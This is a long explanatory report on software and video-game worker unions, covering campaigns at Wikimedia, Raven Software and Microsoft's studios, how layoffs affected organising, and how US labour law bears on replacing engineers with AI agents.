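Jeremy Bernick, one of the organisers, said in KQED's *Staff of San Francisco-Based Wikipedia Demand Union Recognition, Raise Concerns Over AI* (2026) that there was "a lot of fear right now". Bernick named AI as one cause, along with the cost of living and political attacks on public media. Staff wanted better job protection and a say in how the Wikimedia Foundation used AI. In May the foundation had disbanded its Community Tech team, which worked with the volunteers who write the encyclopedia. Those volunteers complained in a petition that most of the team were union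 members. By July, 1,190 of them had signed it and said they would stop editing in support of any strike the union called.

The foundation declined the request on 27 July. Three days earlier its chief executive, Bernadette Meehan, had said there would be a union if a majority of eligible staff wanted one, according to a collection of statements published by Wiki Workers United. The two positions are compatible, because an employer can accept a union in principle and still insist on a secret ballot. But the refusal meant the workers had to wait more than a month longer and go through an election campaign.

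Wiki Workers United (2026) reported in early September that staff had voted for the union by 158 to 14, on a turnout of 81% of the 213 eligible voters. Nearly three-quarters of everyone in the unit therefore voted in favour. The two sides must now negotiate a first contract, so the staff have recognition but no new protection against layoffs yet. A parallel claim by British staff has gone to arbitration over which jobs the unit should include, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

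Employees of another non-profit, the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, have also asked for voluntary recognition, according to CWA's *Internet Archive Workers Launch Union Campaign with Communications Workers of America*.

### How often layoffs came first

The table lists the main campaigns since 2018. "Layoffs first" means that the campaign began mainly because of job cuts at the same employer.

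| Campaign | Main trigger | Layoffs first? | Right to bargain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanetix, 2018 | Dismissal of a colleague | No | No | All the engineers dismissed, later compensated |
| HCL, 2019 | Pay and benefits | No | Yes | Contract in 2021 |
| Kickstarter, 2020 | Dispute over a comic | No | Yes | Better severance, contract in 2022 |
| Glitch, 2020 | Securing good conditions | No | Yes | Contract in 2021 |
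| Alphabet Workers Union, 2021 | Ethics and retaliation | No | No | Minority union |
| Google job security, from 2023 | Layoffs | Yes | No | Buyouts in many divisions |
| Oracle, 2026 | Layoffs | Yes | No | Company refused to deal with the group |
| Meta, 2026 | Recording of computer use | No | No | Programme suspended after a data leak |
| University of California, 2026 | Unequal terms, job insecurity | No | Yes | Joined an existing contract |
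| Wikimedia, 2026 | AI, mistrust, a disbanded team | Partly | Yes | Election won, no contract yet |

Layoffs clearly came before organising in two of the ten cases, and neither group gained the right to bargain. Five groups did gain it, and job cuts may have helped prompt the organising in only one of them, at Wikimedia. Job cuts more often came after workers had begun to organise, as at Lanetix, Kickstarter and Glitch, and among Google's contractors.

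Employer size and timing could explain the pattern as well as what prompted each campaign, so these cases do not show that layoffs prevent unions. The campaigns that won recognition at private employers involved at most a few hundred people, whereas the Google petition would need far more signatures to represent a majority of the company's US staff. The members of Oracle's group had already left the company. The ten cases are also all prominent ones, so they leave out drives that collapsed early.

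Layoffs seem to have become a more important motive over time. None of the five campaigns up to 2021 began with them, while job insecurity played some part in all five since, which fits Mazo's account of the waves. But other motives have persisted. Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager profiled in KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026), became active in the Tech Workers Coalition because of the war in Gaza and the use of Google's technology in it.

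### Why layoffs both start and stop campaigns

Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 US workplaces, including engineers, support staff, logistics workers and union employees. Many had turned to a union for better protection or severance during the wave of layoffs. At one company, workers began their campaign after a popular colleague was fired. When mass layoffs followed, the union used its bargaining position to get better severance packages.

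Other organisers saw layoffs frighten their colleagues into silence. One said that after a second round of cuts, people worried "that their name would be added to the next list". Employees on H-1B visas had to be especially careful, since losing the job could mean leaving the country. Some organisers thought that the industry's belief in individual merit led people to treat a layoff as a personal failure and respond by working harder.

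Job cuts also removed the people campaigns depended on. One company shut down its internal chat system for several weeks during layoffs after learning of union activity, so organisers could not tell who still worked there. At another workplace, management offered every employee a buyout after a round of layoffs. Most people accepted, including the remaining organisers, and the union dissolved. Some later regretted leaving because they could not find work that paid as well. The buyouts that members of the Google campaign want could likewise remove many of its supporters.

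Organising was also difficult at small technology companies. One organiser said that investors withdrew their funding when a union drive became public, and that managers then told staff a vote for the union would probably put the company out of business. Several unions effectively ended when their companies were sold. A buyer that acquires a company's assets instead of its shares may be able to treat the staff as new hires and avoid recognising their union. In one such sale, the new owner laid off most of the workforce without severance.

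Remote work made it easier to organise out of management's sight, but harder to build the trust people need to take a risk together. At one company, US law kept foreign colleagues out of the bargaining unit, and the organisers did not involve them in the campaign. Managers presented the union as hostile to international staff, and the union lost. An engineer in the study thought that technology workers put too much effort into tools and too little into talking to colleagues one at a time. The University of California campaign spent months on such conversations.

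The researchers interviewed only organisers, so the interviews are better evidence of how campaigns succeed or fail than of how many engineers want a union. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they left out some findings that employers could have used against unions. Their interviewees disagreed with the old assumption that a dissatisfied engineer can simply leave. When colleagues would not join because they were already looking for another job, one organiser asked them, "But where are you going to go?" Several interviewees, including engineers, were out of work, some for more than a year.

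## Layoffs and unions in the video game industry

Video games are the part of the software industry where mass layoffs and union growth have most clearly coincided. Since 2022 the games industry has lost more than 50,000 jobs, while thousands of its workers, including many programmers, have won union recognition. But most of those workers work at studios owned by Microsoft, which had promised not to oppose unions, so the layoffs may explain less of the growth than they appear to.

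Amir Satvat, who runs a job-search community for game workers, estimated the job losses below. His estimates appear in GamesBeat's *Game industry layoffs projected to hit 14,259 in 2026* (2026) and an earlier GamesBeat article. The last column covers studios that Microsoft now owns.

| Year | Estimated job losses | Workers in new union units |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,500 | About 50 |
| 2023 | 10,500 | About 300 |
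| 2024 | 15,631 | About 1,860 |
| 2025 | 9,197 | About 1,300 |
| 2026, to late July | 9,781 | Any are included in 2025 |

The union figures for 2022 to 2024 are the combined sizes of the main units formed each year. The 2025 figure was calculated by subtracting those figures from the total of more than 3,500 workers in CWA's *Union Video Game Workers Fight for Rights Amidst Xbox Layoffs*, published in July 2026.

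The layoff estimates are also uncertain. GamesBeat's *Gaming layoffs slowed from 15,631 in 2024 to 9,053 in 2025* compares them with the Game Industry Layoff Tracker, which counts announced cuts and recorded 5,300 in 2025. Both sources show a peak in 2024. At the start of 2026, Satvat forecast 8,025 job losses for the year, then raised the forecast to 14,259 by late July.

### Raven Software

The first union at a large US game company began with job cuts. In December 2021 Raven Software, an Activision Blizzard studio in Wisconsin that works on the *Call of Duty* games, told 12 testers it was laying them off. They made up about a third of the testing team, which had just finished five weeks of heavy overtime and was expecting better pay. Their colleagues walked out, and within days the walkout became an open-ended strike. About 20 testers and 60 other employees took part, out of roughly 300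 at the studio. The strikers had no union to provide strike pay, but supporters donated more than $350,000.

In January 2022 the testers announced that they had formed the Game Workers Alliance, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA). They ended the strike and asked for recognition. Activision refused, so the testers petitioned the NLRB for an election.

The two sides then disagreed about who should vote. The testers wanted their own bargaining unit, while Activision argued that the unit should include the whole studio. The company also said it would spread the testers across Raven's other departments, which would have made them look less like a separate group. Only about 80 people had joined the strike, so the union might well have lost a studio-wide vote. The NLRB accepted the testers' unit in April, and 19 of them voted for the union in May, with no more than three against.

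D'Anastasio (2022) confirms in *Activision Blizzard agrees to negotiations with CWA following historic union vote* that the testers organised because of the job cuts. Activision's chief executive agreed to start negotiations that June, days after CWA accused the company of illegal retaliation. The testers approved a contract in 2025, more than three years after the union vote. It included pay rises, limits on compulsory overtime and some protection in layoffs.

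Raven's testers therefore went through every step from layoffs to a contract, but they were a small group and needed a favourable ruling on the bargaining unit.

### The Microsoft neutrality agreement

Microsoft announced in January 2022 that it would buy Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. It needed regulators to approve the purchase, and CWA had raised concerns about it. That June, Microsoft signed a neutrality agreement with CWA, promising not to campaign against union drives, and CWA supported the purchase. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft reaches 'ground-breaking agreement' with union representing game workers* (2022), the talks between Microsoft and CWA help explain why Activision stopped resisting the union at Raven.

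The agreement replaced the NLRB election with a quicker procedure. Each worker could sign a card supporting the union or vote in a confidential ballot, and a neutral third party oversaw the process, according to CWA. Union organisers could also visit the workplace. If the company and the union disagreed, for example about which jobs belonged in a unit, they would try to settle it themselves before going to fast arbitration, as Microsoft (2022) explained. At Raven, the dispute over the unit had helped delay a vote by about four months.

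These terms took effect at Activision Blizzard 60 days after the purchase closed in October 2023. Microsoft had already followed the same approach at ZeniMax, Bethesda's parent company, which it had bought in 2021. About 300 ZeniMax testers won union recognition in January 2023.

Their campaign began before Microsoft took over. Workers complained about low pay and poor treatment, but did not mention a recent layoff. *Microsoft just got its first ever labor union in the U.S* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that the campaign accelerated after the neutrality agreement. Wayne Dayberry, a senior tester, said Microsoft's promise had made workers confident that they would not face retaliation.

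Neutrality does not oblige an employer to agree to a contract quickly. In 2026, CWA accused Microsoft of deliberately slowing negotiations. *We are not going away* (Kerr, 2026) reports that about 600 Activision testers, who formed a union in March 2024, still had no contract in October 2026 and voted to authorise a strike. They want higher pay and protections against generative AI.

### Which of the new unions include programmers

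The first groups to organise consisted entirely of testers, who usually earn less than programmers and are easier to replace. From 2024 the union also formed "wall-to-wall" units, which include nearly every non-management job at a studio or on a game.

| Unit | Formed | Approximate size | Includes programmers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven Software testers | May 2022 | Under 30 | No |
| Blizzard Albany testers | 2022 | 20 | No |
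| ZeniMax testers | January 2023 | 300 | No |
| Activision testers | March 2024 | 600 | No |
| Bethesda Game Studios | July 2024 | 240 | Yes |
| *World of Warcraft* team, Blizzard | July 2024 | 500 | Yes |
| ZeniMax Online Studios | December 2024 | 460 | Yes |
| Platform and technology, Blizzard | October 2025 | 400 | Yes |
| id Software | December 2025 | 165 | Yes |

The teams behind Blizzard's *Overwatch*, *Diablo* and *Hearthstone* games also formed unions in 2025. The units include artists, designers, testers and others as well as programmers, so their sizes do not show how many software engineers have joined. Blizzard's platform and technology unit is probably the most similar to the staff of an ordinary software company. A principal software engineer with 20 years at Blizzard was on the committee that negotiated that unit's contract.

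### Freelancers, laid-off workers and performers

A bargaining unit covers jobs at one employer, so it does little for freelancers or people who have already lost their jobs. In March 2025 CWA launched United Videogame Workers, which anyone who works in games in the United States or Canada can join directly, including freelancers and laid-off staff. Members can stay when they change employers. The union started with a petition about layoffs and, like the Alphabet Workers Union, is a minority union.

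Union members have also begun to provide financial help to laid-off developers. *We wanted to show what was possible* (Carpenter, 2026) describes a Game Worker Hardship Fund that they set up. Such a fund can help people through a period without work, but it does not prevent further layoffs.

The industry's largest dispute over AI involved performers who already had a union. SAG-AFTRA members who provide voices and movements for games went on strike against several major game companies in July 2024. They feared that studios would use recordings of their work to generate new performances. It was difficult to settle whether AI protections should cover performers whose movements animate a character that looks nothing like them.

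The video game performers' strike lasted almost 11 months. Under the contract that members approved in July 2025, companies need a performer's informed consent to create a digital replica, and performers can withdraw consent for new material during a strike. Film actors did not win a similar strike protection until 2026. The contract also gave game performers an immediate pay rise of about 15%, but it does not cover programmers.

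### The dismissals at Rockstar

Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*, had no neutrality agreement. On 30 October 2025 it dismissed more than 30 employees, most in Britain and the rest in Canada. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) said the dismissed employees were union members or supporters who had been discussing work in a private online group, and accused Rockstar of trying to destroy the union. Rockstar said it had dismissed them for sharing confidential information, and denied that union activity was the reason.

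In January 2026 an employment judge refused the dismissed British workers temporary relief while they waited for a full hearing. The ruling did not decide whether the dismissals were lawful, and the case was still before the tribunal in October.

Organising at Rockstar has also continued. That month Kerr reported that Jenna Kolbe, the company's head of publishing, had said workers "will have a union" if they choose to. The IWGB called this a "green light" for collective action. Kolbe's wording suggests that Rockstar had still not recognised a union a year after the dismissals. The case is better evidence about the risks of organising than about layoffs, because Rockstar did not present the dismissals as a way to reduce staff.

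### Whether layoffs or neutrality mattered more

Microsoft's studios grew more unionised during repeated job cuts. The company laid off 1,900 Activision Blizzard and Xbox employees in January 2024, and the *World of Warcraft* team formed its union six months later. But the neutrality agreement had taken effect at Activision Blizzard only weeks before those layoffs, so the timing alone does not show how much each contributed to unionisation. Comparing workplaces with and without neutrality agreements is more informative.

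| Workers | Large job cuts first? | Employer neutral? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven testers | Yes | No | Recognised after a strike and an election |
| Proletariat | No | No | Union withdrew its petition |
| Lionbridge contractors | No | No | Employer laid off the whole team |
| Rockstar | No | No | Dismissals, with a tribunal case continuing |
| ZeniMax testers | No | Yes | Recognised |
| *World of Warcraft* team | Yes | Yes | Recognised |

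The 57 workers at Proletariat, a Boston studio owned by Activision Blizzard, petitioned for a union election in December 2022, when Microsoft had signed the neutrality agreement but did not yet own Activision Blizzard. CWA withdrew the petition the next month and blamed opposition from the studio's management. Much larger groups of developers at Activision Blizzard won recognition once the agreement applied to them.

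The Lionbridge workers tested *Call of Duty* and other Activision games in Idaho, but the agreement did not protect them because they worked for a contractor. Lionbridge laid off all 160 in June 2024. GamesIndustry.biz's *CWA files Unfair Labor Practice charges against Microsoft supplier Lionbridge* reports that the workers had taken collective action over their conditions, and that Lionbridge attributed the layoffs to the end of a project. That same month, Microsoft and CWA had extended neutrality to all ZeniMax workers, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft QA Contractors Say They Were Laid Off for Attempting to Unionize*. The protection given to people working on Microsoft's games therefore varied greatly depending on who employed them.

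The agreement covered only Activision Blizzard and ZeniMax, so it did not extend to Double Fine, a studio Microsoft had bought separately. Double Fine's 42 employees petitioned the NLRB for an election. They were still waiting for formal recognition at the end of June 2026, according to *Xbox Unions Have Asked To Negotiate Layoff Terms For Months* (Valentine, 2026).

Layoffs alone do not seem to explain the growth of large unions at Microsoft. Electronic Arts, Sony and the game software company Unity all made big cuts in 2023 and 2024, but in those years none of them gained a US union as large as the ones at Microsoft. By 2026 CWA's campaign for technology and game workers had organised more than 7,000 people, about half of them at Xbox.

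However, workers can win a union without employer neutrality. Workers at Sega of America voted 91 to 26 for a union in July 2023 without a comparable agreement, and Raven's testers won even though their employer opposed them. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of neutrality, because CWA had good reason to concentrate its organisers where it expected to win. Each victory could then have encouraged workers at other Microsoft studios.

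Layoffs probably gave many game workers a reason to organise, while employer neutrality largely determined whether they won recognition. This is less encouraging for engineers elsewhere, because Microsoft promised to stay neutral when it needed support for an enormous purchase, and a software company that is cutting jobs to pay for AI usually doesn't need such support.

### Cuts at unionised studios

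Union recognition has not protected Microsoft's game workers from later layoffs, although they seemed fortunate at first. When Microsoft cut 650 gaming jobs in September 2024, none of the people affected belonged to a unit represented by CWA. Even then, the union said in a statement in GamesIndustry.biz's *CWA says Microsoft's job cuts did not impact the staffers it represents* that representation "can't always protect against layoffs".

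That warning proved correct. In July 2025 Microsoft announced about 9,000 layoffs, which CWA expected to include its members. A year later the company announced 3,200 job cuts at Xbox, starting with a first wave of 1,600. More than 400 of the workers cut in that wave were in unionised units, according to the union's complaint, reported in Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*. That was about one in ten of the nearly 4,000 Xbox workers the union represented.

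The cuts were much deeper at id Software, the Texas studio that makes *Doom*, which reportedly lost half its staff (Campbell, 2026, *Doom developer id Software is reportedly losing half its staff*). Lowry (2026), in *Microsoft's Xbox layoffs have hit DOOM dev id Software even harder*, put the number at 136. The studio's union was only seven months old. The union at Bethesda said it had lost "dozens of programmers, artists, designers and testers" (GamesRadar+, *Fallout and Elder Scrolls union says Bethesda layoffs didn't hurt Microsoft's*). There is no good evidence that Microsoft chose these studios because they had unions, but the cuts clearly weakened some of the newest unions.

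Dozens of union members rallied against the layoffs outside id Software's office (DeMotte, 2026, *Union workers rally against Xbox layoffs, fight for protections at Richardson protest*). In August, more than 800 people joined rallies across the United States and Canada, according to CWA's *Save Our Game Workers* (2026). The union also filed charges with the NLRB, arguing that Microsoft should have negotiated before deciding on the layoffs. Aftermath's *Unions File Unfair Labor Complaints Against Microsoft* reports a parallel complaint in Canada. Microsoft said that it respected the right to organise and had begun to discuss the effects of the cuts, according to People Matters.

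Having a contract affected what workers could demand. By June 2026, only the testers at Raven, Blizzard Albany and ZeniMax had one. Valentine reports that these contracts regulated how Microsoft carried out layoffs and how much severance it paid, and the ZeniMax contract also had terms on AI. Unions without a contract had to negotiate over each round of cuts separately. The ZeniMax union learned of the 2025 layoffs only about an hour before the public did.

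The unions also wanted recall rights, which require a company to offer laid-off workers their old jobs if those positions reopen. Microsoft had resisted this demand from the testers, but the larger developer unions thought they had enough bargaining power to win it.

Blizzard's unions won contracts in September 2026, after two years of negotiations. The contracts cover nearly 1,900 workers, including programmers. According to the Communications Workers of America, laid-off members have a right to be recalled to open positions in any of Blizzard's bargaining units for 14 months after their layoff is announced. They also receive four extra weeks of severance, and Blizzard must bargain over its use of AI. The contracts do not prevent the company from cutting jobs, and they do not cover id Software's staff, whose union had no contract at the time of the July layoffs.

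## What United States law allows and prevents

The dispute over Microsoft's layoffs depends on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which governs unions at most private employers in the United States but not at state bodies such as the University of California. The Act gives engineers the right to organise and, if they win a vote, to negotiate, but it does not give them a right to keep their jobs.

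Imagine a private software company with 1,000 engineers, where word spreads that managers want to replace 200 of them with AI coding agents.

### Group action before there is a union

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. Software engineers without a union may therefore act together to compare salaries, ask managers about rumoured layoffs, circulate a petition or stop work. An engineer who complains only about their own pay usually has no such protection.

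Engineers can lose the protection by leaking source code or sabotaging a product. An employer can also permanently replace people who strike over pay or job security, although replaced strikers have priority when suitable jobs open up. In September 2026 the NLRB dropped tests that had given workers some leeway to lose their temper during protected action, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

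Managers may argue against a union, but they may not threaten employees or reward them for opposing it. In NLRB v. Gissel Packing (1969), the Supreme Court held that employers may predict that a union will do harm only if they rely on objective facts and describe consequences outside their control. "Vote for a union and we'll give your work to AI" would be an unlawful threat. An executive who shows that rivals are cutting prices with the help of coding agents is probably within the law, though worried engineers may hear much the same message.

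### Who can join the bargaining unit

The Act does not protect supervisors, so the company can generally fire them for supporting a union. Section 2(11) lists twelve powers over other employees, including hiring, dismissing, assigning, rewarding and disciplining them. Anyone who holds one of these powers, or can effectively recommend its use, is a supervisor if they exercise independent judgment on the employer's behalf.

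Whether an employee is a supervisor depends on their duties, not their job title. A manager whose reviews determine other people's pay is almost certainly a supervisor, while a senior engineer who only checks colleagues' code usually is not. Technical leads are harder to classify. In Oakwood Healthcare (2006), the NLRB ruled that people "responsibly direct" others only if they are accountable for how the people they direct perform. Directing a team of AI agents does not make an engineer a supervisor, because the agents are not employees.

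The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who have no subordinates but use their own discretion to set or carry out company policy. If AI takes over routine programming and leaves engineers with more of the high-level decisions, employers could try to classify more engineers this way.

Professional employees vote separately on whether to share a bargaining unit with nonprofessional employees. The Act defines professional work as intellectual and varied, requiring advanced knowledge normally acquired through long specialised study. Software engineers do not clearly meet this definition, since many learned to program on the job, and the NLRB looks at the actual work they do.

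If a union wants one unit of engineers and testers, and the NLRB classes only the engineers as professionals, the engineers vote on both whether to share a unit with the testers and whether they want the union. If most engineers reject the shared unit, the NLRB counts the two groups' votes on the union separately. The testers could then unionise without the engineers.

### From signatures to a vote

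If 100 of the 1,000 engineers are supervisors or managers, 900 can be in the unit. The organisers need 270 signatures to reach the 30% required for an election. Most organisers collect far more, because some supporters change their minds during the campaign. Only votes cast count towards the majority, so if 700 engineers vote, the union needs 351, or 39% of the unit.

A layoff before a union election changes who can vote. To vote, workers must normally have been on the payroll shortly before the NLRB set the election and still be employed on election day. Laid-off workers can vote only if they have a reasonable expectation of returning in the near future. To decide this, the NLRB considers whether the employer has recalled people before, its plans, and what it told the workers it laid off. Engineers whose work is now done by AI would rarely qualify.

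Suppose 470 of the 900 engineers in the unit favour the union, and the company then cuts 200 jobs, 180 of them in the unit. If supporters and opponents lose jobs at the same rate, the union keeps a majority of 376 among the remaining 720 engineers. If 120 of the 180 were supporters, the union loses by 350 to 370, even if everyone who remains votes as they intended.

The company may not choose people for dismissal because they support the union, but its reasons can be hard to prove. The NLRB's lawyers must show that union activity contributed to the decision. The company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the same people anyway, and a large layoff gives it a ready explanation. Engineers contesting their dismissals can vote in the union election, but the NLRB sets their ballots aside and examines them if they could affect the result.

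### Layoffs between the vote and the first contract

Once the union wins the election, the company must keep existing pay and conditions in place while the two sides negotiate, under the Supreme Court's decision in NLRB v. Katz (1962). If the company challenges the election and loses, it may have to undo changes it made in the meantime.

The rule also covers some uses of technology. In Colgate-Palmolive (1997), the NLRB decided that an employer had to negotiate over hidden cameras in the workplace. A unionised company would therefore probably have to negotiate before starting a programme like Meta's recording of keystrokes.

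Lapeer Foundry (1988) governs job cuts during this period. In that case, the NLRB ruled that an employer must notify the union and negotiate before laying people off for economic reasons, except in emergencies that leave no time for talks. The ruling would help the company's engineers if falling revenue caused the cuts. But a later board can reverse it, because it is a decision of the NLRB, not the Supreme Court.

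Both sides must bargain in good faith, but neither has to agree to a contract or make a particular concession, and the NLRB cannot write a contract for them. There is also no deadline for reaching an agreement, and Raven Software's testers waited more than three years for a contract. Once a year has passed since the NLRB certified the union, employees who oppose it can gather signatures from 30% of the unit and ask for a vote to remove it.

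An employer can delay negotiations for even longer by contesting the election. It cannot appeal the result directly, so it refuses to bargain, waits for the NLRB to order it to bargain, and challenges that order in court. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022. Amazon was still fighting an order to negotiate in October 2026, according to Law360's *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*.

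### Must an employer bargain over replacing engineers with AI?

A mandatory subject of bargaining is a matter on which an employer with a recognised union must negotiate before acting. Pay is clearly one. Decisions to eliminate jobs are harder to classify, and the Supreme Court's two main rulings support different answers.

In Fibreboard v. NLRB (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work at the same plant for less money. The court ruled that the company should have negotiated with the workers' union first. The company wanted to reduce labour costs, which a union can often offer ways to do, and it had not changed its basic operations or made a large investment.

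First National Maintenance v. NLRB (1981) concerned a cleaning company that ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home and dismissed the 35 employees who worked there. The Supreme Court decided that the company did not have to negotiate over closing part of its business. An employer has to bargain over such decisions only if bargaining would benefit labour relations more than it would burden the business. The court did not decide whether employers must bargain over automation, which it said would depend on the facts of each case.

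| What the company does | Closest precedent | Must it negotiate over the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a contractor to do the same programming for less | Fibreboard | Yes |
| Lays off engineers because revenue has fallen | Lapeer Foundry | Yes, except in an emergency |
| Closes a product and dismisses the team behind it | First National Maintenance | Usually not |
| Gives its engineers' existing tasks to AI agents | No direct precedent | Unclear |

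Engineers would argue that an AI agent resembles the contractor in Fibreboard. The company still sells the same software to the same customers, but gets the programming done more cheaply. It may also have invested little, since it can rent the agents by the month. The union could offer something in return for keeping people, such as a pay freeze or retraining.

The company would reply that AI is labour-saving equipment. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion in Fibreboard that employers need not negotiate over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery. His opinion was not the court's main ruling, but the majority in First National Maintenance relied on part of its reasoning. The company would have a stronger argument if it were redesigning its products around AI or moving money from software development into data centres.

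The price of AI may also affect whether employers must bargain over replacing engineers. When employers move work to another site, the NLRB applies a test from Dubuque Packing (1991). Even if labour costs were a reason for the move, the employer can avoid bargaining over it by showing that the union could not have offered enough savings to change the decision. If the NLRB applied the same test to AI, an employer could avoid bargaining over replacing an engineer who costs $250,000 a year with an agent that costs $20,000, because no realistic pay cut would close the gap. Engineers would then have the weakest right to bargain where AI was cheapest relative to their pay.

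The union would have its best case against a company that keeps its products unchanged and openly says it is using AI to save on salaries. An executive who tells investors this may give the union useful evidence. But the law will remain uncertain until the NLRB or a court decides such a case, and the present NLRB may prefer the employer's reading.

Whichever reading prevails, the company must negotiate over the consequences of its decision, known as effects bargaining. This covers severance pay, health insurance, help with finding work, and whether laid-off engineers can apply for other jobs at the company. The company must start early enough for the talks to make a difference. If it does not, the usual remedy is temporary back pay of at least two weeks' wages. For an engineer on $15,000 a month, that minimum is about $6,900, which is unlikely to deter a large company.

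Even if the company had a full duty to bargain over the decision, it could generally go ahead once both sides had negotiated in good faith and reached a deadlock. The union would gain time, information and a chance to propose alternatives.

### Retaliation, slow remedies and work visas

A worker fired for organising has six months to file a charge with the NLRB, and the case can take years to resolve. The agency's staff investigate, and if they find merit in the charge and the employer does not settle, an administrative law judge hears the case. The board's members can then review the judge's decision, and a federal appeals court can review the board's decision.

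The NLRB can order an employer to reinstate a dismissed worker and pay lost wages, minus what the worker earned elsewhere. It cannot impose fines or punitive damages. A well-paid engineer who quickly finds another job might be owed little, even if the dismissal ended the union campaign. At Lanetix, the engineers received compensation but never got to vote on unionising.

The NLRB can ask a federal court to order reinstatement or bargaining while a case is pending, but such orders have become harder to win. In 2024 the Supreme Court required judges to apply the same demanding test they use for other temporary injunctions. Law360's *6th Circ. Won't Rethink NLRB Injunction Standard Shift* reports that the appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee later made it harder to obtain orders that compel employers to bargain. The court refused to reconsider that decision in July 2026.

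Delay does the most harm to engineers on H-1B and similar visas. After losing a job, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. They have the same right to organise as their citizen colleagues but take a greater risk in using it, because a reinstatement order may come long after they have left and they may get less back pay. In Sure-Tan v. NLRB (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that back pay does not accumulate while a worker is not lawfully entitled to be present and employed in the United States.

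### Severance agreements and notice of layoffs

Federal law does not require private employers to offer severance pay. New Jersey requires one week's pay for each year of service in large layoffs, but elsewhere companies can generally decide how much to pay and what to ask for in return. They usually ask departing workers to give up most legal claims, and an engineer who needs the money and has a weak case has a strong reason to agree.

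Workers who sign a severance agreement can still file charges with the NLRB, although they may have given up some of the money they could have won. In McLaren Macomb (2023), the NLRB ruled that employers may not offer severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that restrict workers' Section 7 rights. A new Board majority could overturn that ruling. In a group layoff, an employer that asks workers aged 40 or over to give up age discrimination claims must allow them at least 45 days to decide. It must also give them the job titles and ages of the people it selected for layoff and of those it did not, which shows a pattern in the cuts that workers without a union rarely get to see.

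The main federal law on layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It applies to employers with at least 100 full-time workers and requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A mass layoff means at least 500 job losses at one site within 30 days, or at least 50 if that is a third or more of the workers there. Closing a whole site, or an operating unit within it, also requires notice if at least 50 people lose their jobs. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

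Suppose 600 of the imaginary company's engineers work at the headquarters, 250 at a second office and 150 from home, and no one else works at either office. Cutting a fifth of each group removes 120, 50 and 30 jobs. Neither office loses 500 people or a third of its staff, so a layoff of 200 engineers may require no federal notice. The result could depend on which site the remote engineers belong to. The law was not written with remote workers in mind, and Axios describes it as designed for the mass factory closures of the twentieth century. Companies can also make smaller cuts over a longer period, although layoffs within 90 days of each other may count together.

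California's notice law is stricter. It applies to sites with at least 75 workers and requires notice when 50 or more lose their jobs, whatever share of the staff they represent. Both of the company's offices would meet that test if they were in California. But an employer can still go ahead with a layoff once the notice period ends.

### State laws on AI and job cuts

State laws have so far focused on disclosure and discrimination. In 2025, New York changed its layoff notice form to ask employers whether automation, including AI, contributed to the cuts. The answer depends on what the company is willing to disclose, and a company that answers yes does not have to save any jobs.

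An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in certain employment decisions, including dismissals, and forbids uses that result in discrimination. Similar rules in California prohibit automated decision systems that have a disparate impact on the basis of disability or sex, according to the law firm Carlton Fields (2026). A system has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but harms a protected group more than others without a good enough business reason.

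These laws could help an engineer whom a biased system had selected for dismissal, but they would not help 200 engineers whom a company selected fairly and replaced with AI. There is little sign of a federal law that would help them. The AFL-CIO's technology institute supports several bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act, but Axios reported in July 2026 that Congress had made little progress.

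### The National Labor Relations Board in late 2026

The NLRB can decide cases again. President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member, in January 2025, which left the board with too few members to rule. It went 345 days without a quorum, according to *After a year without a quorum, the NLRB is starting to roll*, a blog post by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions. Regional offices could still investigate charges and hold elections, but hundreds of cases waited for a decision, and employers could delay a case by requesting a ruling that the board could not issue.

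On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed James Macy, who had represented employers for four decades, to the board and gave its Democratic member, David Prouty, a second term (Wiessner, 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*). The board then had three Republicans, one Democrat and one empty seat. By custom, it overturns its own precedents only when three members vote to do so, and the Republicans can now supply all three votes. The reversal on workers' outbursts came a month after the confirmations.

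Before Macy arrived, the Republican members had revived a rule that makes it harder to hold a company responsible as a joint employer of contract workers. That could leave more contract workers with little prospect of bargaining with the company whose work they do, like Microsoft's contractors in the 1990s. The agency also closed its Memphis office to save money, according to Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office*.

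Court rulings have weakened the board's independence from the president. By law, a president may remove NLRB members only for neglect of duty or misconduct, but a federal appeals court upheld Wilcox's dismissal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the removal of a Federal Trade Commission member who had almost identical protection. Wilcox's request for review was still pending in August, but the Supreme Court's ruling makes her case difficult. If a president can remove members at will, union rights may change more abruptly after each election. Companies including Amazon and SpaceX are also arguing in court that the board's procedures are unconstitutional.

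The NLRB's 2023 Cemex decision could still help engineers, but it may not last. Under the older Gissel standard, the NLRB could order an employer to bargain with a union that had not won an election only if a majority of workers had supported the union and the employer's violations were serious enough to make a fair new election unlikely. Cemex made such orders easier to obtain. An employer that receives a demand for recognition backed by a majority of workers must now recognise the union or ask for an election. If the employer then breaks the law badly enough to invalidate the vote, the NLRB can order it to bargain.

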